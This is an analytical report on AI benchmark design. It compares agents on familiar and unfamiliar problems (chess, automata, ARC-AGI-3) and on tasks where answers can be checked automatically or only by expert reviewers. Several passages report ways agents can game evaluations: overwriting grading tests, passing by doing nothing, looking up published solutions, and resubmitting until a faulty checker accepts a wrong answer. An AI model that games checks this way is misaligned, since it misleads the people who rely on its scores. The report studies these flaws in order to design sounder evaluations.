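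This design controls precedent better than the others, but failure is hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1905 than a leading model normally learns from, so the model may fail just because it is weak. Success can also mislead, because a scanned book may carry the wrong date or a preface from a later edition. Hendrik Lorentz and others had also published much of the mathematics of relativity before Einstein, so the model might only need to take the last step. And because the tester knows the answer, the wording of the question can easily reveal which assumption to drop.

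### Familiar questions with something changed

Testers can alter old questions instead of looking for new ones. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under changed rules. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten, so 27 plus 62 makes 100. Anyone who understands why carrying works needs to change only one number in the procedure. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and did much worse in base 9. The experimenters also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rules, because a model that missed the change and answered the usual question would otherwise seem unable to reason.

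A smaller change is to keep a problem's rules and alter its details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Another version added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models then subtracted the five small kiwis. The added remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65% for the weakest models and by about 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Part of that drop may have little to do with memory, since pupils also learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter.

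Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The models they tested were far weaker than those of late 2026, and most could not write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Later models may also have been trained on the papers and on similar problems, which would make the altered problems familiar too.

Programming languages allow the same experiment, since a programmer can solve one exercise in a popular language and again in a rare one. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated a set of Python exercises and their tests into 18 other languages. Models generally did better in popular languages, but they did equally well in some rare ones. OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model of that time, did at least as well in several of the other languages as in Python. It had evidently learned something about programming that did not depend on how much code it was trained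 on in each language.

A rare programming language may resemble a common one, letting the model write almost the same program with different punctuation. It may also be rare because it is hard to use. Some languages were invented as jokes and have so few commands that even adding two numbers takes care. A model that fails in one of these may have seen too few similar programs, or the task may be too hard for most programmers. Giving the model the language's manual helps, because a competent programmer could learn the rules from it, but the language is still just as hard to use.

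### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess has the advantage that the rules never change, while some positions are far more common than others. Pleiss and colleagues tested models on 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Common positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. They came from well-known openings.
- Near-familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal starting position. None was in the database, but they still looked somewhat like the opening of a game.
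- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

The model received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine, Stockfish, then measured how much the move worsened the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If White's move cuts its lead from the equivalent of 1.5 pawns to 0.3, the loss is 120 centipawns. A loss below 10 means the move was practically as good as the engine's choice, while anything well above 100 is a blunder. The loss was capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counted as 1,000 because it loses the game.

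Models from Google and Anthropic, set to do as little reasoning as possible, gave these results:

| | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Both models played well in common positions and badly in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. A good move may be harder to find in a strange position, but a bishop still moves diagonally, so someone who has learned the rules should take longer but still play legal moves. In an earlier study they cite, players had to spot double checks on a board that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower than usual but made errors less than 1% of the time.

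The illegal moves are less striking because the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57 to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards. Without those positions, illegal moves were still more common on less familiar boards, but the difference was smaller. In positions without a check, the older model GPT-4o made illegal moves 32.7% of the time on near-familiar boards and 51.7% on random ones.

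The other detail affects only Claude. In 40% of the random positions, it reasoned at length, although the instructions asked for a short answer in a fixed format, and reached the output limit. The experimenters counted these answers as illegal moves. Without them, Claude's rate of illegal moves on random positions was 54.3% instead of 72%. The positions where it reached the limit were probably not typical, so neither figure is quite right.

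### How the measure changes the result

GPT-5 took the test twice, with minimal and with moderate reasoning. These are its average losses in centipawns, some of which follow from the percentage falls that Pleiss and colleagues report:

| | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Fall | 77% | 85% | 65% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5 on every type of position, but whether it made the model rely less on familiar ones depends on how the gap is measured. The difference between its loss on random positions and its loss on common ones fell by almost two-thirds, from 795 centipawns with minimal reasoning to 287 with moderate reasoning. Relative to the loss on common positions, however, the loss on random positions grew from about 16 times as large to about 25 times.

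Pleiss and colleagues emphasize the ratio, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized. But the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the loss on positions the model already plays well. If reasoning had cut the loss on common positions to 20 centipawns instead of 12, the ratio would have fallen to 15, and reasoning would seem to have narrowed the gap. That difference of 8 centipawns is less than a tenth of a pawn and rarely matters in a game, while the fall of more than 500 centipawns on random positions is worth more than a rook.

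The near-familiar positions also fit the paper's interpretation poorly. Reasoning helped most on these positions, even though the database contains none of them. With reasoning, the loss on them fell from nearly ten times the loss on common positions to about six times, and the absolute difference also shrank.

Leaving out illegal moves changes the result again. The models also wrote each move in a second notation, which Pleiss and colleagues scored separately. Among legal moves in that notation, GPT-5's loss fell from 26 with minimal reasoning to 9 with moderate reasoning on common positions, and from 537 to 186 on random ones. The loss on random positions was therefore about 20 times the loss on common ones at both reasoning levels. This comparison is also flawed, because GPT-5 made a legal move in only 35% of the random positions with minimal reasoning, compared with 87.6% with moderate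 reasoning, and that 35% may have been the easier positions.

How much newer models seem to improve on unfamiliar problems also depends on which models are compared and how long they reason. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss fell by 70% on common positions but only 6% on random ones. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer cut its loss on random positions by 65%. It wrote about five times as much text for a random position as for a common one, which is inefficient, but people also need longer when they can't rely on memory.

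The experiment included no model from after February 2026, and all the models it tested now have successors. It tested Claude and Gemini only with as little reasoning as possible. The results are good evidence that the models of early 2026 relied heavily on familiar patterns when they had to answer quickly, but much weaker evidence about how the agents of late 2026 perform when they have time to work.

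### Are random positions just harder?

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of position differ in more than familiarity. Random positions have fewer pieces, odd pawn arrangements and more immediate threats, so one bad move can lose a queen. They tried to allow for this by comparing each model with a player who picks legal moves at random. The models still did worse by this measure as positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves on random boards were no better than random choices.

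They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program built for chess that plays far better than any human. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns on the kind of position it handled best to 53.7 on the kind it handled worst. That ratio of about 14 is close to GPT-5's 16 with minimal reasoning. A large ratio therefore doesn't show that a player has failed to understand chess. Random positions might be harder, or Leela might also depend on familiarity, because it learned by playing against itself and would rarely have met such positions.

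The experiment included no human players, so it doesn't show how much worse people would do on the random boards. A fair comparison would also need similar conditions, since answering from a line of text with minimal reasoning is more like playing blindfold at high speed than sitting at a board with plenty of time.

### Building small machines

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used another exercise with exact answers, asking models to design finite automata. These are simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and then accept or reject it. The machine's only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them whenever it reads an a.

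All three models first answered 50 questions about the theory correctly. They then designed machines for 90 exercises with solutions available online and 180 new ones. The researchers wrote 60 of the new exercises by hand. For each of the other 120, they generated a random machine and worked out a formula for the strings it accepts, and the model had to turn that formula back into a machine. A program tested each answer on every string of up to six letters and on 2,000 longer ones, and at least two people also inspected it.

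| Model | Published exercises | New exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% |

These are large drops, and the models clearly knew the definitions. But the new exercises were probably also harder. The researchers classified 41% of them as hard, which for the generated exercises meant deeply nested formulas and machines with at least 13 states. The published exercises included many standard ones, such as building a machine that accepts strings ending in "ab", which needs three states.

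Even the two exercises that Shelat and colleagues use to illustrate the effect are unequal. In the published exercise, the third letter from the end must be an a. In the new one, the fourth letter from the end must be an a, and "bb" must never come before an a. All three models solved the first and failed the second. Shelat and colleagues describe the two as requiring similar reasoning, with one more condition in the second. But the smallest machine for the first has 8 states and the smallest for the second has 17, because it must keep track of one more letter and of whether "bb" has appeared. A student new to both exercises would probably find the second much harder.

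Gemini's score on the new exercises rose from 29.3% to 54.0% when the prompt led it through four standard methods of construction. Such a large gain suggests that it did not simply lack the ability to solve unfamiliar exercises. However, when the researchers responded to wrong answers by showing the models strings that their machines handled incorrectly, the models fixed most of the easy exercises but far fewer of the difficult ones. More than half of the difficult exercises that GPT-5.1 first got wrong were still unsolved after three increasingly explicit hints.

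No people took the test, so the results can't show whether the models did worse because the problems were unfamiliar or because they were harder. Still, a high score on published exercises was a poor guide to these models' scores on harder, unpublished ones.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games and compares AI systems with people on them. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win and has to find out by trying things. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

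Several rules limit how much an agent can rely on having seen similar problems. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid similarities to existing games. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones.

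The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves. This follows Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning, with actions as a measure of experience.

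Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve all of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one without training, not that a typical person can finish them all. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, so it describes fairly capable players. The selection also favours people, because the designers removed games that people found too hard but did nothing similar for AI.

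When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Both appeared to be far behind people. The testers stopped a system once it had used five times the human number of actions, so it earned at least 4% for any level it completed. Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

It closed within half a year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others:

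| Release in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. Models tended either to fail or to work out the rules and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded.

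The software around the model greatly affects these scores. In the foundation's standard set-up, the model keeps from one move to the next only the notes it chooses to write down. A second set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. Faisal reports 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

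OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to settings in the testing software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. People taking the test can remember their reasoning between moves. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from forgetting rather than from an inability to learn. But preserving the reasoning can't fully explain the later improvement, because GPT-6 Astra also did far better in the standard set-up than the models released in March.

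### What ARC-AGI-3 says about precedent

In six months, a developer can train a model on thousands of imitation games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this, and about people writing strategies for the games into the software around a model. In one trial, researchers studied three public games and built such software for Opus 4.6. It raised the score from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 on another. So a model that can't work out how to play may do very well once people supply the strategy, and the score doesn't show whether the strategy came from the model or from people.

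If practice on imitation games explains the scores of late 2026, the models must have learned something fairly broad from it, because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones and, as the trial with Opus 4.6 showed, strategies for particular games do not carry over well. A model that has practised on thousands of varied games and can then learn a new one in fewer moves than a person has a useful general skill, judged by whether it can handle unfamiliar games. Its practice would count against it by Chollet's measure, since it had far more experience than the people did.

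Results from less capable models show the risk of relying on older versions of a test. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.42%. Judged only by their ARC-AGI-1 scores, both models would have seemed close to the leading ones. Practice on similar puzzles would explain this pattern, but so would the greater difficulty of ARC-AGI-3's games, which require many more steps and a good memory of what has happened.

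ARC-AGI-3 is nevertheless the strongest evidence here against the idea that agents need precedent. In the spring of 2026, results on its games suggested that the best models couldn't learn unfamiliar tasks, but by the autumn the best models were learning the games in fewer moves than people. The foundation does not regard this as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the screen shows at once when a level is complete. Doing well on them shows that an agent can work without instructions or close precedent, but not that it can work when it has no way to check whether it has succeeded.

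The same jump is a reason to be cautious about the chess results. Opus 4.6, which made illegal moves in most of the random positions, also scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Eight months later, Anthropic's best model scored 97.7%. Opus 4.6's successors may well play much better on random chessboards too, but these games can't show whether they do.

### Separating unfamiliar from hard

The main weakness of most of these tests is that unfamiliar problems are often harder for everyone. Textbooks contain clean exercises with short answers, so a tester who avoids everything in them ends up with awkward exercises, such as a machine with 17 states. If an agent then does worse, the tester can't tell whether it struggled because it had not seen similar exercises or because these were harder.

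The remedy is to test people on the same problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 85% of the familiar problems and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, while students solve 80% and 60%. The agent's score falls by 55 points and the students' by 20. One can write the excess as

$$D = (A_f - A_u) - (H_f - H_u)$$

where $A$ stands for the agent's score, $H$ for the human score, and $f$ and $u$ for familiar and unfamiliar problems. Here $D$ is 35 points. If the students' scores had fallen by 55 points as well, $D$ would be zero, and the agent's drop would give no reason to think that it depends on precedent more than they do.

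This comparison works best when people and agents do about equally well on the familiar problems. Otherwise, the same increase in difficulty can lower their success rates by different amounts. On a logistic curve like the one behind METR's time horizon, an increase that lowers one solver's success rate from 95% to 81% would lower another's from 70% to 34%. The second solver would then seem to depend far more on familiarity.

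Which people take the test also matters. Students who have never seen either kind of problem show how much harder the unfamiliar ones are in themselves, so they are more useful for checking whether the new problems are fair. Experts who know the familiar problems well show how much skilled people rely on precedent, so they are the right comparison for judging whether agents rely on it more. Chess masters, for example, lose most of their advantage in recalling a position when the pieces stand on random squares.

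Each existing study supplies only part of this. The chess and automata experiments compared familiar with unfamiliar problems but did not test people. ARC-AGI-3 tested about 500 people but has no familiar games, so it measures how well agents do on new problems but not how much worse they do than on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest improving their chess experiment by having people play the random positions, and by using rare positions that could arise in a real game and that match the common ones in material and number of legal moves.

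## Tests that vary how easily an answer can be checked

To measure how much an agent depends on quick checks, a tester can keep the task the same and change how the agent can check its work. This is simpler than varying how much precedent the task has, because the tester controls what the agent can run during the test but not what its model has already read. However, changing the checks during the test doesn't remove any benefit the model gained from practising with a checker in training.

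### Changing the check but not the task

One design gives the agent the grading tests in half of the runs and hides them in the other half. SWE-bench always hides them. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes the precautions needed to hide tests when an agent can edit any file. After the agent has stopped, the testing software undoes any changes the agent made to the files that the grading tests will replace, and only then adds the tests. If it finds no tests to run, it records a failure, because a test program with nothing to run might report success. To compare the two halves fairly, the tester also needs a final set of tests that no agent has seen, since an agent that can read the grading tests could write code that satisfies only those.

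Testers can also limit how often an agent may submit an answer for checking. Suppose one agent solves a problem 60% of the time on a single try and another solves it 20% of the time. With 20 independent submissions, both succeed at least 98% of the time, and the threefold difference between them almost disappears. Reporting success at one, five and twenty submissions would show how much each agent depends on the check.

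Checks can also be expensive or slow. If each one uses a tenth of the agent's budget, the agent has to decide which attempts to check, as a scientist does with expensive experiments. Slow feedback matters only if the agent has to commit to its next steps before the result arrives, because otherwise it can wait a week and lose almost nothing.

A tester can instead leave out part of the specification. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells coding agents, quotes a task from another benchmark in which the agent must write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The instructions list the features the agent can skip, point out that the number 1 and the value "True" count as equal, and describe the hidden tests, including the required 5,000-fold speed-up. A real customer might just ask for a faster program. Testers could measure how much the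 detail helps by giving agents the same task with long and short instructions and grading both the same way.

This last design varies how well-defined a task is rather than how checkable it is, and it can easily become unfair. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it counted a task as broken if the hidden tests required something nobody could reasonably infer. The best way to tell whether an omission is fair is to see whether skilled people correctly infer what was left out.

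### Working code that nobody could merge

The most common design is to grade the same work twice, with automatic tests and with expert reviewers. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* did this for 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the programmers' tests. Its code passed all of the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

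METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, at most one per task, and found none that a project could merge, or accept into its code, without further work. These were the faults:

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
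| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, runs that passed the tests had about as many faults as runs that failed, so passing was a poor guide to whether the agent had written documentation or tests of its own. But only four of the reviewed runs passed, so each accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Even if half of all passing runs were good enough to merge, a sample of four would include none that were one time in 16.

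The passing code still had considerable value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix it, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole task.

The study is now useful mainly as an example of how to design such a test. The model it tested is many generations old and had only a basic scaffold. The reviewers had not written the original code, and mature projects like these have unusually high standards for documentation and tests. METR also chose tasks whose authors had written many tests, so the tasks may have been more clearly defined than most programming work.

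### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026) ran a larger version with actual maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

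They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had really merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Someone who compared the agents with a perfect score would therefore blame them for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR corrected for this by dividing:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of agent patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

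The correction accounts for good patches that reviewers reject but not for bad ones they accept. If the maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that $(0.34 - 0.10)/(0.68 - 0.10)$, or 41%, of the patches were good, so the true gap could be wider than METR's figure. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognized some of the human patches.

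The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to code that didn't solve the problem. The gap was about as large when METR counted as acceptable every patch that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way there, so their objections weren't just about minor details.

METR does not interpret this as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. A fairer test would give the agent the reviewers' comments and measure how long it takes to produce an acceptable patch.

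The study doesn't establish whether the gap is growing, a question that matters for predictions about AI progress. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Writing the reviewer's standard down

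Newer benchmarks turn maintainers' judgment into criteria that a program can apply. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote essential requirements, which a patch had to meet before they would merge it, and less important ones for style and readability. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the rest score according to how many criteria they meet.

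In one task, the agent must write a new function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of multi-line warnings and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The code fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these messages would go to the new place.

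In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the second version of the benchmark, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These figures are average scores per patch, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero and no patch scores above 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential requirements in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

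The leading models' scores fell much less than others' when Cognition made the second version of the benchmark harder. Opus 5.5 dropped 9 points, while Kimi K3 dropped 26.5, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version includes more criteria for what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. It also has larger tasks, so the drops can't be attributed to the stricter criteria alone.

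FrontierCode doesn't report how the same patches would do on ordinary tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) makes that comparison on 303 repair tasks from 75 projects, using one set of tests for whether the code works and another for requirements from reviewers' comments. Many repairs pass the first set and fail the second. A program grades both, so the difference comes from the requirements being tested rather than from human grading. Good code is hard to check partly because nobody has written down everything reviewers want. As more of those requirements become tests, developers can also train models on them.

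The size of the gap depends on what the expert has to judge. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair security holes, an expert judged only 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The expert had to decide whether each patch closed the hole, which is a narrower question than whether a maintainer would want the code.

### When the checker is wrong

In each of these studies, the tests accepted work that an expert rejected, but tests can also have much cruder faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. It lacks outcome validity if the checker's result doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten had the first kind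 of fault and seven had the second. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the audit, describes the problems in eight of the ten as severe.

In one task from WebArena, a benchmark that tests how well agents use websites, the agent had to find out how long a route takes. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", which adds up to 53, and the checker accepted it.

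Other faults had larger effects:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible by design, so leaving everything unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the grading tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | Scores are about 31 points too high |
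| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

On the airline tasks, the agent that does nothing outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Any benchmark that rewards doing nothing needs repair. The OSWorld result shows that faults in a benchmark can also make agents score below their ability. The audit is from 2025, and the benchmarks' developers may have fixed some of these problems since.

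Faulty checkers are especially misleading in experiments that compare agents with and without a checker. An agent that can run a faulty checker can keep trying until the checker accepts a wrong answer. Its score then rises even though it hasn't solved the problem, so the experiment exaggerates how much good checks help. This effect is greatest on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong, as the earlier arithmetic on false acceptances showed.

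### Varying checks and precedent together

The two-by-two grid at the start of this report suggests an experiment that varies both factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent and a group of skilled people attempt equally hard tasks in all four cells, and that an existing benchmark draws its tasks unevenly from them:

| | Agent | Skilled people | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
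| Checker and precedent | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Precedent only | 55% | 75% | 10% |
| Checker only | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Neither | 20% | 55% | 0% |

The checker raises the agent's success by 35 points when there is precedent and by 40 when there isn't, an average of 37.5. Precedent raises it by 30 points with the checker and by 35 without, an average of 32.5. For people, the checker adds an average of 12.5 points and precedent adds 17.5. This agent therefore depends on both more than people do, and the difference is larger for the checker.

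The benchmark hides all of this. Weighted by its mix of tasks, the agent's score is

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 55 + 0.1 \times 60 + 0 \times 20 = 83.5\%$$

and the people's score is 82.5%, so the agent looks slightly better than they are. With equal numbers of tasks from each cell, the agent scores 56.25% and the people 71.25%. Neither mix is the correct one for every purpose. A company that only wants to port old programs should care about the top row, while someone predicting when AI will choose research directions should care about the bottom one.

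The checker adds fewer points when there is precedent, but it increases the odds of success by a larger factor. It multiplies the agent's odds by 7.4 with precedent and by 6 without it. Because the direction of the interaction depends on the scale, the study is only weak evidence that checks and precedent partly substitute for each other.

Small samples would limit the conclusions further. With 25 different tasks in each cell, the standard error of the checker's effect is about 9 points. The effect itself is 37.5 points, more than four times the standard error, so this sample is large enough to show that a checker helps. But it is too small to show that checks matter more than precedent, because their effects differ by only 5 points, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference would take about 1,500 tasks per cell. The checker's effect would be easier to measure if agents attempted the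 same tasks with and without a checker, because differences in difficulty would cancel out.

### What such a study needs

The tasks in the four cells have to be equally hard for people, and matching their average working times is not enough to ensure this. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's original times come only from successful attempts. Two tasks could both average two hours by this measure, but if nine out of ten people finish the first and only three out of ten finish the second, the second is harder. Testers should match the failure rates as well.

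People also have to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the agents, with the tests available in some cases and hidden in others. Programmers who normally run tests may do much worse without them, so only the amount by which agents' performance drops more than people's supports the argument.

Agents tested with and without a checker need the same limits on money, time and submissions. An agent with a checker may keep working until the tests pass, while one without it may stop after its first plausible answer. If the first spends $200 and the second $5, the difference in their scores reflects the combined effect of the checker and forty times the spending. Testers can also report how much of each limit the agents used.

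People who grade the work shouldn't know who produced it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed the automatic checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept the change if an AI had written it, and only 21 were more willing. Some of this caution may be reasonable, but in an experiment it would lower the agents' scores regardless of the quality of their work.

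Several graders should judge each piece of work independently, and the study should report how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead. Two graders who each accept 68% of patches at random will agree 56% of the time, because $0.68^2 + 0.32^2 \approx 0.56$. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the graders get from chance to perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

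Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.54. Careful reviewers differ in practice. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers flagged 249.

Finally, testers need a record of everything the agent looked up, since an agent with internet access can find precedent for a task that was meant to have none. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human programmer's solution online, and METR left those runs out. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a stricter rule, under which a run scores zero if the agent consults a source containing the solution. If an agent looks up the answer in 10 of 100 runs and solves 40 of the other 90 by itself, it scores 44% when testers leave out the 10 runs, 40% when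 they count them as failures, and 50% when they don't notice the lookups.

### Is expert grading worth the cost?

Experts are expensive, but they don't have to grade everything. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patches pass the tests. Experts grade a random 60 of these and accept half, then grade a random 40 of the 300 that failed and accept two. The estimated share of good patches is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 36.5\%$$

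with a standard error of under 5 points, for a tenth of the work. METR used a similar approach in 2026 and sent maintainers only a few of the patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch among these for only one of 27 tasks.

Noise in expert grading is a less serious problem when the same experts grade both conditions, because random mistakes tend to shrink a difference rather than create one. If the experts give the wrong verdict 15% of the time in both conditions, a true difference of 37.5 points will look like one of about 26. Comparing expert verdicts with test results is different, because inconsistent experts will reject some good work and create a gap even if the tests are perfect. In that design, it is essential that the experts also grade human work, as they did in METR's study.

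Experts also accept work they shouldn't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers merged. Nine made no significant improvement or slowed the program down. In 17 of the 28 cases where the change came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had helped. FrontierCode guards against this by running an agent's tests on the original program, where they should fail. When a result can be measured, measuring it can be more reliable than having an expert only read the code, and a good study would do both.

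### Does changing the check change the task?

A harder objection is that a test suite helps define the task as well as check the answer. An agent that can read the tests learns the names of the functions it must write and which unusual inputs matter. If it does better with the tests, this may be because the task is better defined rather than because the answer is easier to check.

An experiment with three conditions could separate the effect of the information in the tests from the effect of being able to run them. One group of agents gets no tests, another can read them but not run them, and a third can do both. If the success rates were 40%, 55% and 70%, the extra information would account for 15 points and the ability to run the tests for another 15. The separation isn't perfect, because a capable model can partly work out whether its code would pass without running the tests.

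The tester should withhold ready-made tests but let the agent write and run its own. Programmers often write their own tests, and an agent that invents a good check for an unfamiliar problem shows a useful and fairly general ability. Stopping it from running any code would make the task unlike the work programmers do.

For work such as choosing research directions, there is usually no checker to give agents or withhold from them. A laboratory could still test agents by asking them which of its completed but unpublished proposals worked. It could score their answers against the known results instead of experts' opinions, and the agents would have no check to run and no published answer to recall. People who don't know the results should take the same test, because laboratories mostly carry out proposals that looked promising, and even the best researchers may find it hard to tell which ones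 worked.
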